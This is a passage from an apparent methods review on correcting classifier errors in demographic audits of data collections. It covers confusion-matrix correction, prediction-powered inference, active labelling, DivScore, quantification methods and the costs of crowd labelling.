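For a rare group, the correction can fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check on AI agents that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When q is zero, the corrected share is zero or negative, whatever the error rates. The same would happen in an audit if a classifier never used one of its categories. The paper also warns against applying error rates measured in one unit to counts in another. For example, error rates per face cannot correct a count of images that contain at least one woman.

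### Several groups

With more than two groups, the researcher needs to know how often the classifier confuses each group with each of the others. A confusion matrix is a table of these rates. The one below comes from Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), who trained a skin-type classifier for *Fairness is in the details*, an audit of two face collections. It covers 2,000 computer-generated faces, and each row shows how the classifier labelled the faces that human annotators assigned to one Fitzpatrick type.

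| Human label | Model: I | Model: II | Model: III–IV | Model: V | Model: VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 72.6% | 25.7% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| II | 3.2% | 78.6% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% |
| III–IV | 0% | 16.4% | 80.3% | 3.3% | 0% |
| V | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 84.5% | 10.4% |
| VI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22.3% | 77.7% |

Each column gives one equation. For example, the share that the model labels type I is 0.726 times the true share of type I plus 0.032 times the true share of type II. Five groups give five equations with five unknown true shares, which a computer can solve. In matrix notation, q = Kp, so p = K⁻¹q, where q holds the model's shares, p holds the true shares and K holds the error rates.

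On these 2,000 faces the correction would barely change the shares. The classifier mislabelled 21 per cent of the faces, but the mistakes nearly cancelled, and every reported share was within 1.4 points of the human one. They would not cancel in a collection with a different make-up. The audit's second collection, a sample of CelebA's celebrity photographs, was 22 per cent type I, 56 per cent type II and 10 per cent type III–IV. With the error rates in the table, the classifier would label 18 per cent as type I and 19 per cent as type III–IV. Solving the equations would recover the true shares if the classifier had the same error rates on celebrities as on generated faces.

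Small groups remain a problem because a group's row in the matrix is less reliable when the labelled sample contains few of its members. The annotators found only 37 people with type VI skin in the CelebA sample, so the classifier's sensitivity for that type could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower than measured.

### When error rates do not carry over

Error rates measured on one collection can safely be used to correct a model's counts on another when only the sizes of the groups have changed. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) measured a model's confusion matrix on 421,238 labelled microscope images from the sea, taken in 2013, and used it to correct the model's plankton count for 2014. The frequency of plankton had changed, but a plankton cell presumably looked much the same in both years. The corrected interval contained the count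 from hand labels.

A classifier's accuracy on photographs of people can vary with their source. *FairFace* tested its classifier on three kinds of picture, and it labelled race correctly for 73 per cent of faces from Twitter, 85 per cent from protests and 87 per cent from news media. Between Twitter and the news media, its sensitivity rose from 70 to 89 per cent for Black people but fell from 47 to 15 per cent for Southeast Asian people.

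If 20 per cent of the people in a Twitter collection were Black and the classifier made no false positives, it would label 13.9 per cent of the collection as Black. Correcting that estimate with the sensitivity measured on media pictures would raise it to 15.6 per cent, so most of the error would remain even though the estimate would appear to have been corrected.

Comparisons between collections are even more vulnerable, because a mismatch in error rates affects the two sides differently and dividing by s − f magnifies it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined this using language models to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, s − f was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using a single set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. In simulations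 where s − f was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with the same error rates was more harmful than leaving them uncorrected.

Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately on each side and checking whether the values differ. This is good advice for an audit too, but it requires labels from every collection, and a researcher who has those labels no longer needs error rates measured elsewhere.

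### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, the method that gave the 2023 paper its title, starts from the model's share over the whole collection. The researcher then draws a random labelled sample, compares each human label with the model's label for the same item, and adds the average difference:

estimated share = model's share in the collection + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

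If a classifier labels 47 per cent of the people in a million photographs as women, a researcher can correct that figure by having people label 1,000 of the photographs, chosen at random. In this example, they find 80 women whom the classifier labelled as men and 20 men whom it labelled as women. With women coded as 1 and everyone else as 0, the human labels are higher than the classifier's by an average of (80 − 20)/1,000, or 0.06. Adding this to the classifier's figure gives an estimated share of 53 per cent.

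This estimate is unbiased however poor the model is. If the model's share of women is q and the true share is p, the human labels exceed the model's by p − q on average over the whole collection. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of that difference, and adding it to q gives an unbiased estimate of p. For example, if the model labels everyone a man, q is 0 and the estimated difference is the share of women in the labelled sample. The researcher doesn't need to know s or f, or why the model makes errors. But the sample must be random, and the model must not have been trained on the sample's labels.

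The model helps more when the differences between its labels and the human labels vary less. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(v/n + q(1 − q)/N), where v is the variance of the differences, n is the number of human labels, N is the size of the rest of the collection and q is the share of the rest that the model assigns to the group. For a million photographs, the second term hardly matters.

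If half the people are women and the model mislabels 10 per cent of people, equally in both directions, comparing its labels with 1,000 human labels would give about 900 differences of 0, 50 of +1 and 50 of −1. Their variance is 0.1, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1/1,000), or ±2.0 points. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.25 and a margin of ±3.1 points. Reaching ±2.0 without the model would take 2,500 labels.

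Angelopoulos and colleagues found that using a model's predictions reduced the number of human labels needed by different amounts in different real datasets. In one test, they had human labels for 1,364,122 images of galaxies, hid most of them, and measured how many they needed to show that more than 20 per cent of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 189 labels with the model's predictions and 449 without them. For an estimate of Amazon deforestation the numbers were 21 and 35, but for a study of health insurance they were 5,569 and 6,653, a reduction of only 16 per cent. Using the model's predictions without correction gave an interval that missed the true value in every test.

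### Rare groups and the weighted version

A model with few errors can still make the estimate worse. Suppose a group makes up 2 per cent of the collection and the classifier mislabels 3 per cent of people both inside and outside the group. Human labels alone have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196, and 1,000 of them give a margin of ±0.87 points. The differences between human and model labels have a larger variance, 0.029, because the classifier's mistakes outnumber the members of the group, so the correction widens the margin to ±1.06 points.

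Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the model a weight, w:

estimated share = human share in the sample + w × (model's share in the collection − model's share in the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives the unweighted correction, and setting w = 0 leaves the model out. For values in between, the model's labels are used to check whether the sample happens to contain too many or too few members of the group. If the model labels 5.5 per cent of the sample as members but only 4.9 per cent of the collection, the sample probably contains too many, and the estimate falls by w times the difference.

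The best weight is the covariance of the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model's labels, reduced slightly if the sample is a noticeable part of the collection. With two groups, this ratio is the proportion of true members among people the classifier assigns to the group, minus the proportion among everyone else. In the example, the classifier assigns 4.9 per cent of people to the group. About 40 per cent of them belong to it, compared with almost none of the others, so the best weight is about 0.40. This weight reduces the margin to ±0.69 points, which would require about 1,600 human labels without the model.

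The table compares the methods using labels for 1,000 people drawn at random from a very large collection. "Accuracy" is the fraction of people the classifier labels correctly, both inside and outside the group.

| Group's share | Accuracy | Labels alone | Working backwards | Adding the difference | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | ±3.1 | ±1.5 | ±1.4 | ±1.4 |
| 50% | 90% | ±3.1 | ±2.3 | ±2.0 | ±1.9 |
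| 50% | 80% | ±3.1 | ±4.1 | ±2.8 | ±2.5 |
| 50% | 70% | ±3.1 | ±7.1 | ±3.4 | ±2.8 |
| 50% | 60% | ±3.1 | ±15.2 | ±3.9 | ±3.0 |
| 2% | 97% | ±0.9 | ±1.1 | ±1.1 | ±0.7 |

Chen and colleagues proved that working backwards is always less precise than adding the difference when both use the same large random sample. Working backwards uses the human labels only to measure error rates and ignores what they show directly about the group's share. They also proved that no method can be more precise than the weighted version with the same yes-or-no labels, unless it makes further assumptions. So there is little reason to work backwards when a random sample from the collection is available.

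The weight must be estimated from the labelled sample, so the method is less dependable when there are few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning how many labels a study needs and checks them in simulations with classifiers that are 70 to 90 per cent accurate. In a test with 20 to 100 labels, the chance of detecting a real effect differed from the planned figure by up to 10 percentage points, mainly when the sample was small and the classifier accurate. The same problem could arise in a larger sample when a group is rare, because 1,000 labels would include only about 20 members of a group that makes up 2 per cent of the dataset.

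If researchers train their own classifier and use the same 1,000 labels to correct it, the classifier will make fewer errors on those items than on the rest of the collection, and the correction will be too small. Setting some labels aside for training avoids this but leaves fewer for the correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, split the labels into several parts. They train a model on all but one part, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been left out once. In their tests, this gave narrower intervals than setting labels aside, and the intervals varied less from one trial to the next.

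### Choosing which items to label

Labelling a clear portrait by hand adds little information, because the model would almost certainly get it right. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) therefore give pictures a higher chance of being selected for hand labelling when the model is uncertain about them. For each labelled picture, the researcher divides the difference between the human and model labels by that picture's chance of selection, so a picture with a 1 in 400 chance stands for 400 pictures like it. This keeps the estimate unbiased as long as every picture has some chance of selection, including those the model is certain about.

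Suppose that, in a collection of a million photographs, a fifth are blurred, and the model mislabels 40 per cent of the people in the blurred photographs and 2.5 per cent of those in the clear ones. Its overall error rate is again 10 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 blurred photographs and give a margin of error of ±2.0 percentage points. Labelling 500 blurred and 500 clear photographs instead would narrow the margin to ±1.6 points, about the same as labelling 1,560 photographs chosen at random.

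Shifting the sample too far towards blurred pictures would remove its advantage over a random sample. Under the simplest rule that Zrnic and Candès describe, a picture's chance of selection is proportional to the model's uncertainty. If the model's uncertainty estimates were perfect, this rule would select 800 blurred pictures and 200 clear ones, and the margin would be ±2.0, the same as for a random sample. The even split makes the chance proportional to the square root of the error rate, which is Neyman allocation again, with the model's uncertainty defining the strata.

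Their tests on opinion surveys, census records and proteins showed that active selection can save more than 80 per cent of the labels that a study without a model would need. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that results are worse when the model's uncertainty estimates are wrong. If the model in the example were wrong about 10 per cent of people in both blurred and clear pictures, the even split would give a margin of ±2.3 points, which is wider than a random sample would give.

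In a demographic audit, a classifier trained on few darker-skinned women may mislabel them with high confidence, so a rule based on confidence would select too few of their pictures for hand labelling. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would vary widely between samples because each of the few mistakes found would carry a large weight. Ma and Candès (2026) reduce this problem in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* by learning from data how strongly selection should depend on the model's scores. One of their examples compares the odds of a breast cancer subtype between demographic groups, using a model that reads tissue images.

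### An audit that randomises its labels

Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes tried to build the classifier's errors into a statistical test instead of correcting the shares. Their two collections were 10,000 computer-generated faces, which a company had designed to include nearly equal numbers of White, Asian, Latino and Black people, and 1,500 random photographs from CelebA. Three people without specialist training labelled the gender and skin type of every face, so the researchers could compare an audit based on a few hand labels with one based on many.

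FairFace supplied the automatic labels for gender and age. Its gender labels matched the annotators' for 97 per cent of the celebrities and 94 per cent of the generated faces. Nobody had labelled age by hand, but its age labels matched the estimates supplied with the generated faces 73 per cent of the time. For skin type, the researchers adapted an existing image-recognition network and added a measure of skin colour taken from the pixels. The network was right for 76 per cent of generated faces when trained on at least 1,250 faces, an eighth of the collection.

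On CelebA, accuracy never rose above 65 per cent, a poor result given that always answering "type II" would have been right for 56 per cent of the celebrities. Classifiers also transferred badly between the collections, losing some accuracy when trained on celebrities and tested on generated faces, and much more the other way round.

The audit asked two questions. The first was whether each collection matched a target, which was an even split for gender and the world population for age and skin type. The second was whether the men and women in a collection had the same distribution of ages and skin types. For the first question, the researchers allowed for the classifier's errors as follows:

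1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on faces with human labels.
2. Replace a random part of the automatic labels, equal to the error rate, with random labels drawn from the target distribution. Leave the human labels as they are.
3. Test whether the collection differs from the target.
4. Repeat this many times and take the median p-value.

For the second question, they swapped some people's gender labels at random and replaced some of the age and skin-type labels with the hand labels given to other people of the same gender.

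Each comparison used three standard tests and took the majority result. When the labels were randomised, 20 of the 135 comparisons with a target showed no difference from it, compared with 6 without randomising. Three age groups, 0–2, 40–49 and 50–59, account for 17 of those 20. The 135 comparisons cover only 15 questions, each repeated with up to nine combinations of collection and number of hand labels. For the comparisons between men and women, randomising changed 88 of 126 results, and 84 of those changes made the audit more lenient.

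Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of men and women leans towards finding no difference. They explain that too many false alarms might put people off using the tool, and that encouraging its use matters more to them than catching every difference.

Randomising labels, however, adds to the classifier's existing error. Suppose a collection has 40 per cent women and the classifier is right for 90 per cent of both women and men. Its labels give a share of 42 per cent, because its mistakes move the share towards an even split. Replacing 10 per cent of the labels with coin tosses moves it further, to 42.8 per cent, whereas the misclassification equation would move it back to 40. Randomising protects against some differences that exist only because of the classifier's mistakes, but it does this by making all differences look smaller.

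The results suggest that the tests also miss differences for other reasons. The annotators assigned 1,525 of the 10,000 generated faces to type V, 375 fewer than the target of 19 per cent. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 80. Yet the audit found no difference for type V with 8,000 hand labels, and even without randomised labels only one of the three tests detected it. The audit did detect the difference four times with fewer hand labels, but the paper counts those results as false rejections.

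When this audit reports a difference, the finding deserves some confidence. For example, it found that women in the CelebA sample were much younger than men, with 73 per cent of women but only 36 per cent of men in their twenties. A result of "no difference" is much weaker evidence. The researchers hope that companies will use the tool to show that their training data comply with the European Union's AI Act, and those companies would benefit from every difference the audit misses. A corrected share with its margin of error would be more informative. If the skin-type classifier had the same error rates on a million faces as on the 2,000 in the confusion matrix, the weighted method with 1,000 random labels would estimate the share of type III–IV to within 2.1 points, compared with 2.9 from the labels alone.

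### Corrections in recent audits

Some audits from 2026 report a classifier's counts without correcting them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, an audit of two image generators, describes its automatic gender, race and age labels as "consistent proxies" rather than ground truth. Consistent labels are enough to compare the generators only if the classifier makes the same mistakes on both.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) applies a correction when it estimates, from recordings of city council meetings, what proportion of speakers are members of the public. This is a role and not a protected attribute, but the calculation is the same. One program separates the speakers with 89.4 per cent accuracy, and a language model that can process audio then classifies them with 87.7 per cent accuracy. The researchers corrected each city's share with the misclassification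 equation and found that the main differences became larger. If the error rates are the same in every city, the correction always has this effect, because dividing by s − f enlarges every gap. The larger gaps are better estimates, but they are not additional evidence that the gaps exist.

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) presents a related method for auditing whether a model works equally well for different groups. The method first adjusts the model's predictions using other information about each person, then fills in the missing labels with the adjusted predictions. It is designed for medical records, where people have labelled only a tiny part of a very large dataset.

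### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If the labellers take 5 per cent of women for men and never make the opposite mistake, a collection with 50 per cent women will come out at 47.5 per cent, even with a perfect classifier. Prediction-powered inference would count the classifier's correct labels for those women as errors and adjust the estimate accordingly. The method estimates the share that the labellers would have reported if they had labelled everything. This is a reasonable target for perceived gender, but a questionable one for skin tone, where another group of labellers might give a different answer.

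*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* lists three sources of error, which are the two programs and disagreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa was 0.723). *Skin Deep* reviewed 50 papers on skin tone and found only nine that described the labelling process in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported the distribution of skin tones.

Leaving out difficult cases also makes a classifier's error rates look too low, as in the LAION-400M classifier's own test. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) had four trained annotators label the age, gender and race of social media users, but dropped ambiguous or gender-neutral profiles from the test set. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* used FairFace for all its counts, but tested it only on pictures where a detector had found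 the right number of faces. The labelled sample should therefore keep its ambiguous items and give "can't tell" its own category in the confusion matrix.

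## Estimating shares by similarity to a small reference set

Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of human labels from every collection, which is expensive for an auditor with hundreds of collections. Keswani and Celis designed DivScore to avoid this. People label one small control set, usually of 50 items, and a program estimates the disparity in any similar collection from how closely its items resemble the two halves of the control set.

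Keswani and Celis accept that a random sample is reasonable for a single collection, but for many collections they consider hand labelling too slow and crowd annotation too expensive. They add that attribute classifiers need large labelled datasets for training and may be biased. DivScore needs no help from the company that owns the collection, so they suggest that outsiders could build it into a browser plug-in that reports the gender balance of Google's image results.

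### From similarities to shares

DivScore compares items through their feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture or a text. Similar pictures tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and Keswani and Celis add 1 so that no score is negative. For a control set of women and men, the method works as follows:

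1. Average the similarity between every woman and every man in the control set. This is the between-group similarity.
2. Average the similarity between every two women in the control set, and do the same for the men. These are the within-group similarities.
3. Average the similarity between every item in the collection and every woman in the control set, and do the same with the men.
4. For each group, subtract the between-group similarity from the collection's similarity to that group. Divide the result by the group's within-group similarity minus the between-group similarity. This gives the group's estimated share.
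5. Subtract one share from the other to get the disparity.

Suppose the between-group similarity is 1.10 and the within-group similarity is 1.45 for both women and men. The collection has an average similarity of 1.345 to the women in the control set and 1.205 to the men. The estimated shares are:

women: (1.345 − 1.10) / (1.45 − 1.10) = 0.7

men: (1.205 − 1.10) / (1.45 − 1.10) = 0.3

The disparity is therefore 0.4. The calculation works because women in the collection should have an average similarity of 1.45 to the women in the control set, and men should have an average similarity of 1.10 to them. If women make up a share p of the collection, its average similarity to the women in the control set is 1.45p + 1.10(1 − p). This has the same form as the misclassification equation, with 1.45 in place of the sensitivity and 1.10 in place of the false-positive rate. DivScore solves it for p in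 the same way.

Like a correction that uses error rates from another dataset, DivScore assumes that women in the collection look like women in the control set, and men like men, although the sizes of the groups can differ. Keswani and Celis warn, for example, against using a control set of full-body pictures to audit a collection of portraits.

If the assumption fails, the error can be large. Suppose the women in the example collection dress differently from those in the control set, so their similarity is only 1.30 to the control women and 1.15 to the control men. If 70 per cent of the collection are women, its average similarity to each half of the control set is 1.24. DivScore would estimate both shares at 0.4 and report a disparity of zero. The shares add up to 0.8 instead of 1, which should make the auditor suspicious, but wrong shares can also add up to 1.

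### The gap between groups

Keswani and Celis use γ (gamma) for the difference between within-group and between-group similarity, which is 0.35 in the example. Because DivScore divides by this difference, a small γ magnifies every error. On portraits of members of parliament, they measured a γ of about 0.35 for gender but only 0.08 for skin tone. At those values, an error of 0.01 in the collection's average similarity to one group changes that group's estimated share by about 3 percentage points for gender and 12.5 points for skin tone.

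The control set also has to supply the estimate of γ. If the true γ is 0.08 but a particular set of 50 portraits gives 0.04, the estimated disparity doubles.

For their first test, Keswani and Celis used the 1,270 portraits from *Gender Shades*. In each of 100 trials, they set aside 200 portraits as a source of control sets and drew collections of 500 from the rest, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. Each control set contained 25 random portraits from each group.

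For gender, the estimates averaged close to the true disparity in every collection and varied little between trials. For skin tone, the average was also close, but single estimates varied so much that some error bands extended beyond ±1.5, although a disparity must lie between −1 and 1. These averages are over 100 control sets, but an auditor has only one, so their skin tone estimate could be far from the true disparity.

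### Choosing better examples

Keswani and Celis reduced this variation by choosing the control set instead of drawing it at random. They started with a larger labelled set and scored each item by its average similarity to its own group minus its average similarity to the other group. They then picked the highest-scoring items, half from each group. To avoid near-duplicates, they subtracted a penalty from an item's score if it closely resembled one already chosen. They called the result an adaptive control set.

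With adaptive control sets, γ rose from 0.35 to 0.96 for gender and from 0.08 to 0.34 for skin tone. The estimates varied much less, especially for skin tone, but their average no longer matched the true disparity. Keswani and Celis attribute this mismatch to the selection method, which no longer picks portraits at random from each group.

This could happen if the chosen women resemble each other more than they resemble other women. Suppose the within-group similarity is 1.60 and the between-group similarity is 0.90, but an ordinary woman has a similarity of 1.45 to the chosen women and 1.05 to the chosen men. A collection of only women would then appear to be 79 per cent women and 21 per cent men. The penalty for near-duplicates works against this effect, so the size and direction of the bias are hard to predict. The labelled portraits left out of the control set could be used to measure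 how ordinary women and men score, and dividing by the gap between those scores would remove most of the bias.

The selection may also favour stereotypes. Keswani and Celis warn that a control set with a large γ for gender might leave out transgender people. They recommend reviewing the chosen items by hand and having organisations publish their control sets for comment.

The second test used about 20,000 of CelebA's celebrity photographs, which have labels for details such as eyeglasses. Keswani and Celis made a separate collection for each of 29 details and used the same control set of 50 photographs for all of them. With adaptive control sets, the estimated gender disparity was close to the true one for almost every collection, and the errors were smaller than with random control sets. This is the best evidence for reusing a control set across different collections, because men with moustaches,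 for example, don't look quite like men in general. However, all the photographs came from one dataset of celebrities.

The third test used tweets, with dialect as the protected attribute. DivScore again followed the true disparity on average, and adaptive control sets usually gave smaller errors. But the labels treated as true came from the Twitter dialect model, and Keswani and Celis kept only tweets to which it gave a probability of at least 99 per cent for African-American or White English. That left about 1.2 million of 60 million tweets and excluded those that were harder to classify. The feature vectors were averages of word vectors, and the dialect model also relies on words, so the test mostly shows that two methods based on vocabulary agree about the clearest cases.

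### Whether the method is cheap

Keswani and Celis count the 50 items in the control set as the labelling required. An adaptive control set requires more, because they chose its 50 items from 200 labelled portraits or tweets, or from 500 labelled celebrity photographs. Labelling 200 random items from one collection would give the share to within 7 percentage points, without any assumption about what women and men look like.

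A random sample of 50 from the collection itself had a lower error on skin tone than DivScore with random control sets. It also did well on the celebrity photographs. Keswani and Celis reject this approach because each collection needs a new sample. They also tried a self-training method, which labels the clearest items first, adds them to the control set and repeats. Its estimates were more biased than DivScore's but had a lower error overall. The method needs no extra human labels, but they consider it impractical because its computing time grows with the square of the collection's size.

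With 29 collections, a control set starts to save work. Labelling 50 photographs from each would take 1,450 labels, while the adaptive method takes 500. Dividing those 500 labels among the 29 collections would give each about 17, with a margin of error of ±24 points. However, the 950 labels saved would cost only about $119 at the crowd price of 12.5 cents a picture.

Keswani and Celis also prove a limit on the error, but it is uninformative for a control set of this size. For gender in the portrait test, they report a limit of about 5, but the disparity can only range from −1 to 1. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the control set's size, so reducing it to 0.1 would take about 125,000 labels.

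The theorem also implies that a control set should grow with the logarithm of the collection's size. This is a saving compared with labelling everything, as Keswani and Celis point out, but a random sample doesn't need to grow at all. The logarithm appears because their proof requires every item's similarity to be close to its expected value, whereas an audit needs only the average to be close.

They report that the actual error for gender was at most 0.5, much smaller than the limit. An error of 0.5 in the disparity is still 25 percentage points in the share, so a collection with 50 per cent women could appear to have 25 or 75 per cent. If 0.5 was the worst result in all the trials, DivScore was probably about as accurate for gender as a random sample of 50, whose worst error over so many trials would be roughly 0.4. Either way, a single estimate with an error this large couldn't reliably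 show whether a moderately unbalanced collection has more women or more men.

No direct test supports the claim that DivScore is more cost-effective than crowd annotation. Keswani and Celis explain that crowd-labelled datasets usually lack true labels for comparison. But they could have asked a crowd to label the parliamentary portraits and compared its errors and costs with DivScore's. They acknowledge that crowds can answer questions that a similarity score can't, such as whether search results show women in a sexualised way.

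DivScore also depends on a trained model, because its image features came from VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet's labelled photographs. If those features distinguish lighter-skinned women from men better than they distinguish darker-skinned women from men, DivScore will undercount women in collections where many of the women have darker skin, just as a biased classifier would. The published charts show gender and skin tone separately, so they can't reveal this problem.

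Newer features might separate the groups better. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP's features to compare web images with the Chicago Face Database, whose 597 subjects reported their own gender and race. The study audited a CLIP-based filter for training data and found that it was more likely to remove images related to some groups, including older women and younger men. It assigned a label to each image, so it didn't test DivScore. It does show how easily a reference set can differ from a collection, since studio portraits look little like most pictures on the web. CLIP also weakens the original case for DivScore, because it can label gender fairly accurately without a large dataset labelled for that task.

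### Quantification

Estimating each group's share without trying to label every item correctly is an established problem in machine learning, called quantification. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, trace the name to a 2005 paper by Forman and list uses in market research, ecology and epidemiology.

DivScore is closely related to one of these methods, distribution feature matching. In *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023) average the features of each labelled group and find the mixture of those averages closest to the collection's average. They prove that correcting a count with a confusion matrix and an earlier method based on average similarities are both special cases of this procedure. When two groups have the same within-group similarity,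 the procedure gives essentially the same disparity as DivScore, but it keeps each share between 0 and 1 and makes the shares add up to 1. Half the squared distance between the two group averages, which is γ for DivScore's similarity, controls the procedure's accuracy.

Dussap and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks as the collection grows, so the control set doesn't have to grow with it. But with 25 labelled items per group, their bound is also too loose to be useful.

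Other methods use the probability a classifier gives each item. One, known as SLD after its three inventors, starts from the group's share in the labelled data and repeats two steps until the estimate settles. It averages the probabilities to get a new share, then adjusts each probability to fit that share. For example, if women were half of the labelled data but the new estimate is 30 per cent, a picture's 60 per cent probability of showing a woman drops to 39 per cent. Another method, HDy, estimates the share by mixing the histograms of classifier scores for labelled women and labelled men in different proportions and finding the mix that best matches the histogram for the whole collection.

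*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) tested these methods on a problem close to a demographic audit. A bank that hasn't recorded applicants' sex may want to know whether it accepts women and men at the same rate. If it can estimate the share of women among accepted applicants and among rejected ones, it can calculate both acceptance rates. The table shows the average error in the estimated gap between those rates, where the gap can range from −1 to 1. The census data come from a 1994 US survey and use high income in place of loan approval. The credit data come from a Taiwanese bank.

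| Method | Census, over 15,000 labels | Census, 1,000 labels | Credit, 10,000 labels | Credit, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the classifier's labels | 0.382 | 0.230 | 0.345 | 0.429 |
| Count corrected with error rates | 0.103 | 0.159 | 0.341 | 0.535 |
| Averaging probabilities | 0.299 | 0.213 | 0.325 | 0.204 |
| Corrected average of probabilities | 0.061 | 0.112 | 0.259 | 0.512 |
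| SLD | 0.055 | 0.081 | 0.190 | 0.171 |
| HDy | 0.110 | 0.219 | 0.251 | 0.222 |
| Copying the share from the labelled data | 0.397 | 0.295 | 0.334 | 0.210 |

The researchers varied the groups' shares in the data under audit for the columns with more labels and in the labelled data for the others, so the number of labels isn't the only difference. The corrected counts worked well on the census data, but on the credit data with 1,000 labels they did much worse than assuming that the labelled data had the right shares. Sex was hard to infer from credit records, and small errors in the estimated error rates had large effects, much as they do for DivScore when γ is 0.08.

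SLD had the lowest error in all four columns, but its accuracy depends on the classifier. When Fabris and colleagues switched from logistic regression to a support vector machine, whose scores they had to convert into probabilities, SLD's error in the last column rose from 0.171 to 0.445. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) help explain both results in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. They show that methods like SLD find the right shares, given enough data, if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. They also find that correcting with a confusion matrix is less efficient because it discards information about the classifier's confidence.

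Fabris and colleagues see a privacy benefit in methods that estimate group shares well but label individuals badly. In some of their tests, the corrected average of probabilities gave accurate shares even though the classifier behind it was worse than random at identifying individuals' sex. DivScore doesn't guarantee this protection, because anyone can compare a single picture with the two halves of the control set and label the person accordingly, as the self-training method does.

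All of these methods assume that each group looks the same in the labelled data and in the collection. The usual tests make this true, because researchers draw samples from a single dataset and vary each group's share. Keswani and Celis did this with the portraits and the tweets. When González and colleagues also changed the data in other ways, many methods that had worked with different shares became unreliable, and none worked under every kind of change. Scraped collections may also contain cartoons, empty rooms and people who belong to neither group. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) found only one earlier set of guarantees for data with such extra items, by Dussap and colleagues.

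Recent work has done more to improve the estimates than to relax the assumption. Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, present a method that handles many groups at once and gives the uncertainty of each share, which DivScore doesn't do. They tested it on 42 datasets, but the image datasets mostly show digits, clothes, animals and objects rather than people. Quantification studies also tend to use many more labels than a control set contains. For each of three datasets, *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) used 2,500 labelled items to train a classifier and another 2,500 to train the methods that estimate the shares.

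### Where reuse pays

A reusable control set saves the most when there are thousands of small collections from one source. Guilbeault and colleagues studied 3,495 categories, and a margin of ±10 points in each would take 171,255 labels in total. Those labels would cost about $21,400 at the same crowd price, compared with $62.50 for a control set of 500. DivScore also suits collections that change every day, because it only has to add or remove the similarities of the items that changed.

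The savings come with a risk that separate random samples avoid. A control set that happens to contain unusual women distorts the estimate for every category, and averaging over thousands of categories doesn't remove the error. The method is therefore better at finding categories that differ greatly from the rest than at measuring the average disparity.

An auditor can check whether a control set fits by labelling random samples from a few of the collections, including those that look least like it. A hundred labels give the disparity in one collection to within 0.20, enough to expose an error like the one in the earlier example, where DivScore gave 0 instead of 0.4. The labels can also improve the estimate for that collection through prediction-powered inference. This method works with any numerical score, so the auditor can use each item's similarity to the two halves of the control set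 in place of a classifier's label.

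## Choosing a method and reporting the result

Crowd labels cost 12.5 cents a picture before platform fees if each picture gets three judgements, each judgement takes ten seconds and workers earn $15 an hour. At that rate, labelling costs $125 for an audit that needs a thousand pictures and $25 million for one that needs 200 million.

### Three budgets

To measure the share of women in one collection to within ±3 percentage points, an auditor needs 1,068 labelled pictures. Labelling them costs about $134 and takes workers nine hours in total. If the pictures are so unclear that workers can assign a gender to only 61 per cent of them, as with the occupation images that Celis and Keswani collected, the auditor needs about 1,751 pictures, and labelling costs about $219.

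Measuring 1,000 sub-collections, such as the image results for 1,000 occupations, to within 5 percentage points each takes 385 labels per sub-collection, or 385,000 labels in total, and costs about $48,000. The cost falls to about $35,000 if each sub-collection has only 1,000 pictures, and to $10,000 if each has 100.

The margin of ±5 points applies to each sub-collection separately, with 95 per cent confidence. If the true shares are near one half, about 50 of the 1,000 estimates will be off by more than 5 points, and a list of the ten most male-dominated occupations may well include some of these. Keeping all 1,000 estimates within ±5 points with 95 per cent confidence would take 1,645 labels per sub-collection and cost about $206,000.

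Labelling each of the 199.9 million people in LAION-400M would cost about $25 million. It would keep 1,000 full-time workers busy for ten months.

The wage and the speed are both guesses, so the table varies them.

| Assumptions, with three judgements per picture | One collection | 1,000 sub-collections | Everyone in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, $10 an hour | $45 | $16,000 | $8.3 million |
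| 10 seconds, $15 an hour | $134 | $48,000 | $25 million |
| 30 seconds, $20 an hour | $534 | $192,500 | $100 million |

A single collection is affordable on any of these assumptions. Almost no one could afford to annotate LAION-400M, since even one judgement per person at the lowest price would cost $2.8 million. The assumptions matter much only for the sub-collections, because many research groups could pay $16,000 but few could pay $192,500.

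### Four methods compared

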